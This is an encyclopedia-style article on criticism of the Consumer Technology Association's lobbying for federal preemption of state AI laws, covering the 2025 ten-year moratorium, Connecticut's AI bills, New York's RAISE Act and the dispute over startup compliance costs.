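# Criticism of the Consumer Technology Association's lobbying on state AI laws

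## What the Consumer Technology Association asked for, and who objected

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) is an industry-funded US trade association best known for CES, the technology show it runs in Las Vegas each January. Since 2024 it has pressed Congress to pass national AI rules that would override state laws, and in 2025 it backed a plan to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. State legislators, AI safety groups, consumer groups and some journalists have opposed these proposals. They argue that the proposals would leave AI with few or no rules and would mostly benefit the largest technology firms. CTA responds that small firms suffer most when every state writes its own law.

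The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) began in 1924 as the Radio Manufacturers Association and took its present name in 2015. Its trade show, CES, dates from 1967. CTA has more than 1,200 member companies and counts 80 percent of them as startups and small businesses in its *CTA Comments on FTC AI Policy Statement* (2026). Members include Amazon, Apple, Google, Panasonic, Sony and Verizon, according to Digital Today's *Tech group including Amazon, Apple, Google urges US Senate to pass CLARITY*. In a statement to a House subcommittee, the Consumer Technology Association (2026) counted more than 148,000 attendees and 4,100 exhibitors at that January's CES. CTA also publishes technical standards, lobbies in Washington and the state capitals, and sponsors congressional travel to CES.

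Gary Shapiro has led CTA since 1991. He became executive chair on 1 January 2026, and Kinsey Fabrizio, already president, also became CEO on 1 May, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CTA Names Kinsey Fabrizio CEO as Gary Shapiro Shifts to Executive Chair* (2026). Shapiro stayed on as leader of the board and a spokesperson. Because these changes came in 2026, most of CTA's statements on AI from 2024 and 2025 carry his name as chief executive.

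### Preemption, moratorium, floor and ceiling

Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can expressly preempt state laws in a statute, or a court can infer preemption where state and federal law conflict. How much authority a state loses depends on the form of preemption.

Suppose Congress required AI developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and one state required them to report within three. If the federal deadline is a floor, a national minimum that states may exceed, the state can keep its three-day deadline. If it is a ceiling, states may not set a stricter deadline, and the 15-day rule applies everywhere. A moratorium bars states from enforcing their AI laws for a fixed period, whether or not federal rules replace them. If Congress had set no deadline, a developer might then not have to report incidents to anyone.

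Some opponents of preemption want a federal minimum standard that states can exceed. In June 2026, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) publicized a letter asking Congress to "set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it."

### From national rules to a ten-year halt

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) published a national AI policy framework in September 2023. On 19 April 2024, in CTA's *CTA Statement on the Need for National Artificial Intelligence Rules* (2024), Shapiro asked Congress to pass "appropriate, effective, and preemptive national rules for AI". Hundreds of state bills were pending, and he argued that a fractured set of state laws would keep smaller companies out of the market. Three weeks later, CTA (2024) pointed to bills in California, Colorado and Connecticut as proof that Congress had to act. The April request was for federal rules to replace state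 ones, and it did not include a period in which neither applied.

House Republicans proposed such a period a year later. On 11 May 2025 the staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee published section 43201(c) of the budget bill, under which "no state or political subdivision may enforce any law or regulation" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years (quoted in IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*). States could still have passed AI laws, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* pointed out, but they would have had little reason to pass laws they could not enforce. *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, by the legal scholar Hung (2026), stresses that the section went far beyond ordinary preemption, because it applied to state laws whether or not they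 conflicted with any federal rule and put no other oversight in their place.

The Consumer Technology Association (2025) wrote to House Speaker Mike Johnson on 20 May 2025 that it "enthusiastically supports" the moratorium. Three leaders of its Entrepreneur Council signed the letter. They denied that supporting the moratorium meant giving up on oversight, writing that existing consumer protection and civil rights law would deal with harms while Congress developed a risk-based federal framework.

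Two days later the House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. By then its sponsors had narrowed the moratorium to exempt state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

The Senate could not simply adopt the House text because Republicans were moving the bill through reconciliation, a special procedure for budget measures. The Senate's Byrd Rule bars provisions that mainly concern other policy from such bills. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. His version, published on 5 June, offered $500 million through BEAD, a federal broadband program, but only to states that paused their AI rules, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025).

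In a second letter, on 24 June, Shapiro urged the Senate's party leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, to "preserve the 10-year moratorium" in the final bill (Consumer Technology Association, 2025). He did not mention the broadband money that the Senate's version now depended on.

The text kept changing in the last week of June. The Senate parliamentarian, who had first cleared the provision, advised Cruz to rewrite it, and a new draft followed on 27 June (Center for American Progress, 2025). Cruz then reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium. Under the deal, the pause would last five years, and states could keep enforcing laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, images and likenesses, provided those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Broadband Breakfast reported these terms in *Cruz,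 Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* while senators were already voting on amendments.

The deal collapsed that night when Blackburn joined Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to remove the provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July 2025, according to the Senate Press Gallery's log (2025). Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it. Accounts differ on how long the pause would have lasted. Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) gives five years for the final text, while Cantwell's announcement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, gives ten.

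That vote is limited evidence of how senators view a ban on state AI laws, since Cruz himself voted to remove the provision he had championed. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, attributes its defeat to the way its sponsors had to draft it for a budget bill, and does not believe that nearly every senator rejects such a ban. Still, the opposition crossed party lines. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* lists among the opponents state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors.

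### The executive order and CTA's position in 2026

CTA kept pressing its request. *Testimony of Kinsey Fabrizio*, delivered to a House subcommittee in September 2025, presented CTA as the voice of a $537 billion industry and argued for a federal AI framework. Later that year, House leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. Congress declined a second time, as the law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026).

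President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order put pressure on states rather than imposing a moratorium. It directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from one part of the BEAD broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It also gave the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) roles in the effort. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order, and the law stays in force until a court or Congress sets it aside or the state repeals or amends it. Even the Consumer Choice Center's *American AI Leadership Requires a National Framework*, which supports preemption, conceded that executive orders "are, by design, limited".

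Shapiro welcomed the order on the day Trump signed it, describing it in the Consumer Technology Association's *AI Regulation Must Happen at the Federal Level, CTA CEO Says* (2025) as "breathing room" for innovators and time for lawmakers to write a national policy. In January 2026 CTA asked Congress to "enshrine the national framework". On 20 March the White House published recommendations for a law that would set a "minimally burdensome national standard", and CTA backed them the same day. CTA also agreed that some rules are needed, writing in *One Nation, One Rulebook, CTA Lauds Administration's National AI Framework* (2026) that children "need special protection" and that harmful deepfakes "should be regulated".

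The Consumer Technology Association's (CTA) fullest recent statement is its 31 July 2026 comment to the FTC. The FTC had proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI systems that would, by implication, preempt a limited set of state laws. CTA called this "insufficient" and predicted years of litigation. It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws expressly, "across a wide range of AI issues", with the exceptions in the White House recommendations. As in 2024, CTA was asking for a national law, and the comment does not mention a moratorium.

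Congress has been moving toward something narrower. On 4 June Fabrizio welcomed a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In the Consumer Technology Association's *CTA Welcomes Dedicated Bipartisan Collaboration on AI Policy* (2026) she said that it "helps advance the conversation", which falls well short of an endorsement. Obernolte and Trahan introduced their FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It covers only frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, and as introduced it would have barred states from adding new duties for them on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, according to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan released an outline that replaces this bar with a federal minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. That would not give CTA the single rulebook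 it asked for in July.

### The case in four premises

CTA's letters and statements vary in tone, but the argument in them is fairly constant. It rests on four premises.

1. State AI laws conflict, and complying with them hurts small firms most. This is the patchwork argument. The Consumer Technology Association wrote in May 2025 that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending, and that only the largest companies, "those with armies of compliance lawyers", could cope with 50 sets of rules.

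2. Congress will use a pause to write national rules. In June 2025 Shapiro described the moratorium as giving Congress "the space to establish a rational, unified national framework".

3. States keep enough power through technology-neutral law, meaning law that applies to conduct such as fraud or discrimination whether or not anyone used AI. Under the moratorium, the Consumer Technology Association argued, states could still act against deceptive practices, discrimination and safety risks "without singling out AI systems".

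4. The internet of the 1990s shows that the approach works. CTA credits the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 with holding back state and local rules while the commercial internet grew.

Some of CTA's requests depend on these premises more than others. A moratorium depends heavily on Congress later passing national rules, because until then only general law would apply. A statute that overrides state rules and sets national ones at the same time avoids that gap. One can therefore accept the argument against a patchwork of state laws and still reject the moratorium.

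The bill counts also need care because pending bills have no legal force. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another technology trade group that favors preemption, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about one in nine.

CTA also regularly says that China will overtake the United States if state laws slow American firms down. That may be a reason to hurry, but it is as good a reason for Congress to pass a law quickly as for states to stop enforcing theirs.

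### The critics

State legislators of both parties say they regulated AI because Congress had not, and they want to keep the power to do so. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* reports that more than 260 of them wrote to Congress against the 2025 moratorium. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* reports that more than 290 signed a letter against preemption in the defense bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, was still arguing for state authority on 1 December 2026. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes his objection to a proposed three-year preemption clause: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Fiefia would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and the states handle children's safety,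 deepfakes and fraud.

Safety and consumer groups object that preemption would remove existing protections before Congress has provided better ones. Writing for the consumer group Public Citizen, Branch warned in *Stop AI Preemption* that section 43201(c) would give Big Tech "a decade of unregulated power".

Some journalists and commentators have questioned whether the moratorium was a step toward national rules. *Buried in Congress's Budget Is a Push to Halt AI Oversight*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, argued that the moratorium would create "a vacuum" rather than a national standard.

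Many of these critics did not name CTA. Branch criticized the budget provision and "Big Tech". In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Trump's Executive Order on AI Preemption*, Ben Winters attacked the order as an effort "to prop up Big Tech". The industry speaker on Fiefia's panel came from CCIA rather than CTA. These objections apply to CTA only because it supported the same measures, as did many others. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the moratorium was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other major companies. In its May 2025 letter to Johnson, CTA nevertheless rejected the description of the moratorium as a concession to "Big Tech" and called the reality "precisely the opposite".

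## Does asking for federal rules mean asking for no rules?

In spring 2024, while Connecticut's legislature was debating an AI bill known as SB 2, CTA's Douglas Johnson told a reporter that "good policy needs to happen at the federal level." The bill's main champion, Democratic state senator James Maroney, argued, "Saying you want Congress to make regulations is saying you want no regulation." Government Technology carried both remarks in one article.

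Maroney's sentence could mean that CTA asks for federal rules because it expects Congress never to write them. It could also mean that a state that waits for Congress may go years without AI rules, whatever CTA hopes for. CTA's letters and proposals are the best evidence of its motive, but they support more than one interpretation. The effect of waiting depends on what Congress does, and the record on that is clearer.

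### Three years of bills in Connecticut

The 2024 version of SB 2 covered general-purpose AI as well as systems it classed as high-risk. Fortune reported that companies would have had to adopt a risk management policy before releasing a high-risk system and keep technical documentation, some of it public. The legislature's General Law Committee approved the bill 22 to 0.

CTA opposed the bill. Johnson and a colleague wrote to Maroney and his House co-chair that the bill's "burdensome, top-down regulations" would reach far beyond Connecticut. CTA also warned in a public statement, *Consumer Technology Association Opposes Connecticut SB 2* (2024), that states with similarly broad AI laws would get lower marks in its 2025 State Innovation Scorecard, which ranks the states.

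Connecticut's Senate passed SB 2, but the bill died after Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, said he would veto it. Lamont did not want Connecticut to go first and worried that AI startups would choose Georgia or Texas. But he said that if Washington would not lead, perhaps the states should, provided they acted together. Some advocates had suggested a version of this idea in which parts of the law would take effect only once neighboring states passed similar laws.

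Fortune noted that technology executives usually warn against regulation out of self-interest, but concluded that "both the CTA officials and Lamont have a point." It argued that state-by-state rules would be burdensome and that state lines make little sense for a technology that crosses them. This is a good argument for a federal law, but it doesn't address what state legislators should do while there isn't one.

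When Maroney brought SB 2 back in 2025, CTA took a different approach. CTA (2025) wrote to him on 25 February that it still preferred national rules, but it also proposed changes to the bill. It accepted the attorney general as sole enforcer, asked that companies get more time to fix violations, and wanted the bill to state that individuals could not sue. It asked that companies assess a system's impact when they substantially modified it, instead of every year. It opposed the new duties for general-purpose AI and called consumers' proposed rights to correct, examine and appeal "overly broad".

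One of CTA's drafting requests could have greatly narrowed SB 2. The bill regulated AI that was a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision", a term that Colorado's similar law uses for decisions in areas such as housing, employment and health care. CTA wanted the definition of "substantial factor" to include the words "principal basis". An employer that used software to rank applicants but left the final choice to a manager might then have argued that the law did not apply.

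These requests would have greatly weakened SB 2 but still left Connecticut with an AI law. Twelve weeks later, CTA endorsed the ten-year moratorium, which would have stopped the state from enforcing SB 2 even if Maroney had accepted every change CTA wanted. The bill failed anyway, stalling in the House after the state Senate passed it a second time and Lamont again threatened a veto, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Senate Rejection of Federal Ban on State AI Laws* (2025).

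By 2026 Maroney had a new bill, SB 5, and CTA had softened its tone further. On 6 April CTA (2026) thanked him for his "focus on AI" and agreed that "we need guardrails in place to protect Americans". At that point SB 5 covered issues from catastrophic risk in large AI models to the use of AI in employment. CTA asked for definitions that matched those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and for rules on AI companions that would not cover customer service chatbots or voice assistants. It also objected to a new category of regulated company, the "operator", and advised Connecticut to concentrate on developers and deployers. On 29 April CTA (2026) sent a similar letter to Roland Lemar in the state House, without the points about operators and companions.

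CTA's tone changed more than its position. In both April letters, it still asked Connecticut to wait on the model-level part of SB 5 until the state had seen how the model-level laws in California and New York performed, and it didn't suggest how long that should take.

On 7 May, CCIA, which also opposed the bill, asked Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it, Broadband Breakfast reports. One of his objections in 2024 had been that Connecticut would be going first, but by then California and New York were already ahead.

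### The "false choice"

Maroney developed his argument in a 2025 open letter against the moratorium, which he wrote with legislators from six other states and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. The letter, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* (Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues), does not name CTA. It argues against an article by Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, which the legislators treated as the best statement of "the Big Tech position". Like CTA, Frazier and Thierer had warned that a patchwork of state rules would undermine American AI.

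The legislators called this a false choice, arguing that the real alternative to messy state laws was "essentially zero enduring federal AI law", not a coherent federal law. They did not object to a federal privacy or AI law "with teeth" but thought one unlikely, since Congress had discussed privacy for many years without passing a comprehensive law. They also noted that China regulates AI more at the national level than the United States does and has caught up regardless, which counts against the idea that regulation makes a country fall behind.

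The argument depends on a prediction that Congress won't pass federal rules, which Congress could prove wrong. But under the moratorium, states would have immediately lost the power to enforce their AI laws, before anyone had written the federal rules meant to replace them. If Congress had then passed none, the states alone would have borne the consequences.

### Fabrizio before Congress

Fabrizio testified for CTA before a House subcommittee on 17 September 2025. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill, but she asked for it again. She said a ten-year pause "gives Congress the time it needs" to develop a framework that would preempt state law.

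Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, disagreed. She told the members that the moratorium would have "threatened states' rights and the public interest", and that 38 states had enacted more than 100 AI measures since January. She favored national rules too, including independent audits and a federal privacy law. But she thought it was too early for the federal government to limit the states while they were still experimenting. She also noted that people who lose money to AI scams turn to their state attorney general.

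In the transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), no member of the subcommittee challenged Fabrizio directly on the moratorium or asked what would happen if Congress still had not acted after ten years. Nancy Mace, the Republican chair, asked why the moratorium was so important and then largely agreed with the answer. The Democrats present, Shontel Brown and Suhas Subramanyam, spent most of their time on jobs and bias.

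Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, came closest to testing Fabrizio, though his question was friendly. After asking about privacy, he invited her to describe the federal framework she wanted. She said it should be technology-neutral, preemptive and risk-based, and should remove liability for companies that complied. When Burlison asked for specific rules, she replied, "I would love to get back to you with specifics."

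CTA was asking Congress to suspend state laws for a decade on the promise of something better. Its president could say what would happen to state law and to companies' liability, but was much vaguer about what companies would have to do. This was one answer in a five-minute round of questions, so it would be unfair to make too much of it.

### What CTA would put in place of state law

In her written testimony, Fabrizio went a little further, calling for "baseline expectations" on explaining, documenting and testing AI systems, along with flexible rules and limits on "speculative lawsuits". She was summarizing the national framework CTA published in 2023, which is the group's main evidence that it does want rules.

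Shapiro described that framework to a Senate forum in November 2023. According to his *Written Statement of Gary Shapiro* (2023), it builds on NIST's guidance for managing AI risks and gives companies different responsibilities depending on whether they develop, deploy or implement a system. Companies could choose safeguards to suit the risks of their own products. The framework also includes a safe harbor, a form of legal protection that a company could qualify for by certifying that it followed an accepted standard or by having an outside body certify this.

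The framework is a real proposal, which weakens the claim that CTA wants no rules. Its weak point is self-certification. If a company can earn legal protection by vouching for its own compliance, much depends on who checks the claim and what happens when it is false. By comparison, Connecticut's 2025 bill would have required yearly impact assessments and given rights to consumers, and CTA objected to both.

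CTA has consistently asked Congress to act. In July 2024, Shapiro told the Senate Commerce Committee that Congress "urgently needs to act" and asked it to include preemption in any final AI package (Shapiro, 2024). When CTA endorsed the moratorium the following May, it offered its framework to Speaker Johnson as one way to fill the gap (CTA, 2025).

The association also supports a federal privacy law. Shapiro told the 2023 forum that a law which "allows states to add additional requirements" would confuse consumers and developers. He wanted one national standard that states could not exceed.

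Fortune cited the lack of a federal privacy law as a reason for Congress to regulate AI nationally, while Maroney and his co-authors cited it as a reason not to count on Congress. CTA's experience gives the legislators some support. It was asking for a national privacy law in 2023 and was still asking in April 2026, when it and other business groups welcomed a new House bill, the SECURE Data Act. Their joint statement, *Business Associations Welcome Federal Data Privacy Legislation* (2026), praised the bill for building on "state privacy frameworks with proven, strong consumer protections". Those frameworks exist because states were free to enforce privacy laws while Congress was deciding what to do.

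### What happened in the 1990s

CTA also responds by citing two earlier laws, the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. Both limited the states, but neither did what the moratorium would have done.

The Telecommunications Act replaced one set of rules with another. Section 253 barred states and cities from keeping companies out of the telecommunications business, but it preserved their power to protect consumers and public safety if they treated competitors evenly. The act also put new federal duties on established local phone companies, which had to connect rivals to their networks, and it assigned state regulators to settle disputes over the terms.

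The Internet Tax Freedom Act is closer in form because it was a moratorium. For three years it barred new state and local taxes on internet access, as well as taxes that singled out online commerce. States could still collect ordinary sales tax, and those that already taxed internet access could continue. Congress also set up a commission to study the issue. It then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016, without ever creating a federal tax to replace the state ones. Because the goal was to keep internet access untaxed, the lack of a federal tax was not a failure, but it makes the act a poor precedent for the claim that a pause leads to federal rules.

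Shapiro's 2023 statement named Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a better example of Congress restraining the states and letting an industry grow. The law shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and it overrides conflicting state law without putting a regulator in its place. Critics are happy to discuss it too. Maroney and his co-authors wrote that "low-touch advocates" had "left us all out to dry" on social media.

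Congress's wider record favors the critics. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reviewed how Congress had handled technologies from aviation to genetically modified food and found that it "does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement." They also cite a Supreme Court ruling that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it sets up a federal scheme that regulates private conduct there. The closest thing to an exception in their account is the airline deregulation of 1978, when Congress cut back its economic rules for airlines and barred states from regulating fares, routes and services, but kept federal safety rules.

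The history of federal regulation suggests that a moratorium on state AI laws could make federal rules less likely. Industries have tended to accept national regulation once they feared a growing number of state rules more than a single federal one. Carmakers resisted a national emissions standard while only California had limits, then asked for one when New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own. Food companies followed a similar course on nutrition labels. A ten-year moratorium would have removed that pressure from AI companies as soon as it took effect. CTA might have kept asking for a federal law out of conviction, but its members would have had far less reason to accept a demanding one.

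### Floor or ceiling in 2026

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, does contain federal rules. It would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but states could still regulate how people use AI. Fu and Phillips-Robins had suggested a similar division as a starting point because they thought the case for federal regulation was strongest for the development of large models.

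In return, AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and would "federalize" frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

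Safety groups objected at once. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the existing floor into "a federal ceiling". More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states, led by a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican, then signed a letter opposing it. They wrote that the draft would override state laws on developing any AI model "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*).

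Taken literally, that claim goes too far, because the draft did include a federal framework. The lawmakers had a stronger argument about the mismatch in scope. The draft would block state laws on the development of any model, but its main safety duties would apply only to the largest developers. A state could lose a rule about a smaller company's training data without getting a federal rule in its place. The quoted parts of Carson's statement and the lawmakers' letter don't mention CTA.

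The FRONTIER Act is the part of the package that Obernolte and Trahan formally introduced in July. By September, it had not moved beyond its referral to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

At the 1 December panel where Fiefia spoke, the two sides' positions were closer than their slogans. Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that what mattered was a harmonized national approach. Keith reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, also wanted Congress to lead, but by matching the strongest protections in state law and leaving courts to resolve direct conflicts between state and federal rules. If Congress did that, states would have less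 reason to add their own rules, and companies would have less need for a federal ceiling on them.

CTA's position on the bills is unclear. Its March 2026 call for "one rulebook," its July request for express preemption and its stance on privacy all suggest that it wants a ceiling. But when it welcomed the June draft, it said only that a national framework should avoid a patchwork, and did not say whether states should be free to go further. It does not appear to have commented publicly on the FRONTIER Act or on Trahan's plan to turn the act's preemption clause into a floor. A floor would give CTA the federal AI rules it has sought since 2023 but leave stricter state laws in force, so its response would show whether it cares more about federal rules or preemption.

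## Would a halt protect small firms, and what would the public lose?

CTA bases much of its case for halting state AI laws on the cost of compliance for startups. In its June 2025 letter to Senate leaders, the Consumer Technology Association (2025) warned that this cost would overwhelm startups "before they can even get to market". Fabrizio added that September that paying lawyers to interpret conflicting laws leaves firms with less money for engineers. Both statements assume that state laws apply to small firms and differ enough to make compliance expensive. CTA also assumes that general law would protect the public during a halt.

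### A thousand bills, a hundred laws

CTA's count of more than 1,000 state AI bills in 2025 is about right for bills introduced. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL, 2025) counted only about 550 in mid-May, when CTA was already citing 1,000. But PYMNTS reported that an NCSL official later gave a total similar to CTA's and said about 100 had become law.

The number of laws depends on what one counts. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, puts the 2025 total at 159. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI transparency rules, counts 73. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* covers only the 210 bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, of which legislatures passed 20.

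The lowest count fits an objection from the Consumer Federation of America. Winters (2025), in *Senators, Vote to Remove this Dangerous AI Moratorium*, wrote that very few bills had passed and that many of those were "procedural or supportive of AI development". Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing*, likewise found that a fifth of the 2025 bills dealt with state agencies' own use of AI. A bill requiring an inventory of government software, for example, would place little burden on a startup that sells a photo app.

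Still, two conflicting laws are enough to cause a firm problems. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) argues on behalf of startups that inconsistency hurts them more than any single rule. At least a dozen chatbot bills became law in 2026. A small company that offers a chatbot nationwide has to understand both Oregon's law, which lets individuals sue, and Tennessee's, which makes it a felony to knowingly train AI to do certain things, such as provide emotional support.

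Six state attorneys general said the worry about a patchwork of state laws was overstated because states build on one another's laws, according to Fox Rothschild's *Six State Attorney Generals Object to Proposed AI Enforcement Moratorium* (2025). They were partly right. Babwah Brennen found that most of the new chatbot laws follow ones that California and New York passed in 2025 and require companies to warn users that they are not talking to a human. But the states still disagree about age checks and parental controls.

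Williams and Winters (2025), in *Debunking Myths About AI Laws and the Proposed Moratorium*, defended Colorado's 2024 law on AI in major decisions as narrow and easy to comply with. The state's legislature disagreed and, under pressure from a federal lawsuit, replaced the law in May 2026 with a lighter one before the original took effect. The industry's complaints therefore had some merit, but the state addressed them without a federal moratorium.

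In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) reply that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs already cope with differing state rules. They add that AI companies comply with European rules stricter than any state's. The comparison with other industries shows that an industry can survive some variation, but those industries also have extensive federal rules, which AI mostly lacks. Sanders and Schneier also have in mind "some of the most valuable companies globally", and CTA has never disputed that such companies can cope.

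### What compliance costs

Independent estimates of compliance costs are scarce. The most detailed comes from economists whom California commissioned to assess new privacy rules, including rules on automated decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. They estimated that the automated-decision rules would cost each business $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year, for 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time, and 15 to 30 percent as much in later years. A separate duty to assess privacy risks would take another 120 hours, or $6,768.

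In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) thinks these figures are too low, partly because many small firms would have to hire contractors at much higher rates. He also calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable". The economists had asked industry experts how long the risk assessments would take, but used their own judgment to extend those answers to automated decisions.

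A $30,000 compliance cost could hurt a company with ten employees and would hardly affect Google. That supports CTA's claim that compliance weighs more heavily on small firms. But the $30,000 covers only one state's rules. To show that a patchwork of state laws is the problem, CTA would need to know how much more a firm pays to comply with a second state's law once it complies with the first.

The industry's best-known figures also don't measure the cost of rules varying from place to place. The App Association (2025) cites an EU-funded study in which compliance made up 17.22 percent of the cost of building a regulated AI system. That is the cost of complying with rules, whether or not they vary. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, say that small California businesses will pay nearly $16,000 a year, but their figure includes privacy and cybersecurity requirements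 as well as rules on algorithms.

The Chamber also estimated that applying Colorado's original requirements nationwide could eliminate 92,000 jobs. In that scenario every state has the same rules, so there is no patchwork. A federal law as strict as Colorado's would presumably eliminate as many. The estimate supports lighter regulation, which CTA also wants, but does little to show how much harm comes from differences between state laws. The App Association has conceded that "the full economic impact remains uncertain", in a passage that S&P Global quotes.

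The burden is still real. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which opposed the moratorium, accepts that preemption could spare startups high compliance costs. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), ARI's analysis of the state laws at risk, includes this point before setting out what the public would lose.

### A frontier law and a hiring law

The startup argument is stronger against some laws than others. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers companies that train frontier models. Training must use more than 10^26 computing operations to qualify, which very few companies can afford. The act's main duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of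 the risks from internal use of their models.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* places lighter duties on smaller frontier developers than on large ones. Smaller developers must publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents, usually within 72 hours. Only large frontier developers face the act's civil penalties for failing to publish or report, which reach $1 million for a first violation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use other developers' models or build products on them are not frontier developers.

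CTA opposed the bill in June 2025, before New York had adopted the revenue test. The version that passed that month already covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). CTA's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) acknowledges that the bill was meant for the largest models. It argues that strict rules would hurt startups indirectly by discouraging companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and adapt and which many startups build on.

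That could happen, but the memo gives no example or estimate. The final law also addresses one version of the worry. It counts only the computing power that a company itself uses to train a model, so adapting someone else's open model does not make a startup a frontier developer. CTA had a more practical objection to mandatory outside audits, arguing that there were too few qualified auditors. The amended law does not require audits, though large developers must describe how they use outside experts to assess risks.

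Laws on hiring tools are different because they regulate deployers, the firms that use AI on applicants or staff. A law Illinois passed in 2024 prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups, and requires them to tell employees when they use AI in employment decisions. A small employer that buys off-the-shelf screening software could have to comply even though it built no AI.

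Two 2025 California bills raised the same problem. SB 7 would have let workers appeal automated decisions, and the Consumer Technology Association (2025) warned that it could reach a small business that uses AI only to schedule employees. AB 1018 covered automated decisions more widely, and a business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce asked legislators to exempt firms with 100 or fewer employees (CalChamber, 2025).

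An exemption of that kind would help small firms without stopping enforcement of every state AI law. It would have a drawback, because a person wrongly rejected by a 60-person company is no better off than one rejected by a large company, but legislators can weigh that drawback one law at a time. A moratorium would also have relieved the largest AI developers of duties that no small firm has.

### Which bills CTA opposed

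Trade groups often fought these bills together, so it is easy to credit CTA with positions that others took. In May 2025 eight organizations and one individual signed a joint letter against the RAISE Act, R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The signers, including CCIA, NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and Engine, argued that the bill would hold back "upstart model developers". CTA did not sign, but it made its opposition clear in a memorandum four weeks later.

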